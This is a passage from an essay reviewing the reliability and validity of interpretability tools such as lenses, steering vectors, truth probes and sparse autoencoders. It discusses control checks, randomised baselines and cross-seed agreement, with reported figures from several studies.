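The early layers of larger models are disputed as well. *R-lens* fits its lens in the same way as the Jacobian lens, except that the backward pass treats certain factors, such as the one that normalises each activation, as constants. On the misspelled word "aganst", this lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens never showed it at that position. The improvement grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. This pattern suggests that the Jacobian lens has a systematic error in early layers, but the new backward pass might also make single prompts less noisy. If the Jacobian lens's split halves agree closely at a layer where it misses concepts that the R-lens finds, sampling error is not the reason.

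### Steering the wrong way

A steering vector's name usually describes a behaviour, so the vector is valid to the extent that adding it produces that behaviour. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors for the 36 behaviours in Braun's convergence experiments, using 250 samples to build each vector and 500 other questions to test it. Steering increased the model's average preference for the answer that shows the behaviour with each of seven types of training prompt. But it reduced the preference on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompt type. The share of questions with a reduced preference ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours.

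Sampling error explains little of this. If effects across questions are roughly normally distributed, a wrong-way share of 35% means the average effect is about 0.39 standard deviations. A vector from 250 pairs typically has a cosine of 0.95 or more with its target. If the average effect is proportional to that cosine for vectors of equal length, perfect convergence would reduce the wrong-way share only from 35% to about 34%.

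The larger error is to assume that an average difference between activations means the same thing for every question. Braun and colleagues found that steering more often had the opposite of its intended effect where the activations for positive and negative answers overlapped along the vector's direction.

### Checks that can expose an invalid tool

A check is informative only if an invalid tool would probably fail it. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) expresses this as a ratio, the probability of a result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For the truth probe, a split-half agreement of 0.988 is equally likely whether or not the activations contain information about truth, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement is not evidence either way.

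| Check | What passing it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score comes from the probe's flexibility | A confound that goes with the real labels |
| Nuisance labels | The probe responds to that nuisance | Nuisances that nobody thought of |
| Random or untrained parts | The score needs no learning | Whether the learned parts are the right ones |
| Shifted data | The tool relies on a cue that is absent or reversed in the new data | Cues common to both sources |
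| Intervention | The model ignores the direction | Whether the effect is specific to the named concept |

Shuffling the labels as a control breaks their link to both truth and length. The truth probe's held-out AUROC would fall from 0.998 to about 0.50, so the probe would pass this check even though it still measures length. Labeling statements by length is a more informative control. The probe separates long false statements from short ones with an AUROC of 0.997, so it clearly lacks discriminant validity.

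An ideal control removes the property and changes nothing else. *Phantom Evidence* warns that this is sometimes impossible, because surface features may depend on the property. In those cases, it suggests using several imperfect controls and checking how far they agree.

The standard randomisation check for a probe is to refit it on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead randomises parts of the dictionary, using three kinds of baseline trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values, the second fixes the encoder directions at random values, and the third keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

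| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores therefore can't show that a dictionary has learned meaningful directions. They also don't show that training achieves nothing, because every baseline had some trained parts. Even in the third baseline, as much as 36% of a direction's squared length could be new.

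The third baseline can also be used to estimate how much agreement a shared start can produce. If two dictionaries start from the same random directions and each moves as far as the baseline allows, to a cosine of 0.8 with its starting directions, but in unrelated ways, their matched directions would still have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues designed this baseline after noticing that ordinary decoder directions stay near their starting values even after the loss levels off.

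Synthetic data allow a more direct test because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%.

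Testing the truth probe on shifted data, such as statements of equal length, reveals that it relies on length. But it is hard to know what to shift. The probe would still pass on a new topic if true statements there also happened to be longer. *Phantom Evidence* therefore treats each new dataset as another chance to refute a claim, not as a guarantee that the claim is true. It also recommends reporting whether the test used held-out examples from the same source or unseen subjects or sources, since the former is a weaker test.

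**Interventions.** Removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Neither test shows that the direction affects only that behaviour. A direction for formal language might also change how often a model deceives. *Case Study* points out that researchers seldom measure such side effects, and that demonstrations often amplify a feature to 5 or 10 times its normal level, at which the model may no longer work normally. In the last row of the table above, a dictionary with random parts did as well as a trained one at targeted editing, so an intervention needs a matched control, such as removing an unrelated feature that is equally active.

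### Does an unreliable tool have to be invalid?

*Case Study* argues that low agreement between seeds limits the validity of dictionary features, however convincing a single run looks. This argument applies the reliability ceiling to dictionaries and assumes that every run estimates the same target.

The assumption that both runs are noisy estimates of one target can fail. In the synthetic experiment by Song and colleagues, the cosine between runs was 0.77. Under that assumption, the expected cosine with the true features could be at most √0.77, or 0.88. The observed figure was 0.95, so the runs disagreed partly because they found different acceptable answers.

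*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained three small neural networks to solve each of six physics problems, such as the flow of heat along a line, and then trained three dictionaries of 512 features on each network. Across dictionary seeds, matched features had a mean cosine of 0.33 to 0.37, and only 1% to 2% exceeded 0.7. That mean is not far above chance, since the closest of 512 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine of about 0.27 in the networks' 128 dimensions.

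Patil and colleagues nevertheless report that the features' causal effects were stable. For each physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, they removed the feature that tracked it best and recorded where the network's solution changed. They measured localisation as the share of the domain that contains 80% of the change. This share averaged 0.32 for the features, compared with 0.59 for principal components, the main directions of variation.

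Their own formula explains how this could be stable while the directions are not. Removing feature k changes the solution at each point by

Δu = z_k × (W d_k)

where z_k is the feature's activation at that point, d_k is its decoder direction and W is the network's fixed output layer. The factor W d_k is the same everywhere, so it affects the size of the change but not its location. Two features with perpendicular directions and identical activations would have exactly the same footprint, provided that neither W d_k is zero.

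But the study doesn't demonstrate the stability it reports. Its evidence is a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six problems, measured across seeds of the physics network. To show that localisation survives a change of dictionary, the study would have to hold the network fixed and compare that network's three dictionaries. The results table that Patil and colleagues cite also gives much larger standard deviations, from 0.11 to 0.33, across quantities and seeds together.

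It is also unclear whether localisation is specific to the chosen features. As a control, Patil and colleagues removed features that were similarly active but did not track the quantity. They define the comparison so that a negative number means the chosen feature is more localised. The averages were positive for four of the six problems, so by that definition the controls were more localised on average in those four, but the paper describes positive values as an advantage for the chosen features.

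Preference directions are better evidence that unstable parameters can give stable results. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction to each of two groups of users. The cosine between the two directions was 0.372, which limits either direction's cosine with its target to √0.372, or 0.61. The directions' scores correlated at 0.924, so the limit for the scores is √0.924, or 0.96. The lower limit applies to claims about which concept a direction represents, but not to claims about which responses people will prefer. Those claims are subject only to the higher limit, and they still need to be tested against people's actual choices.
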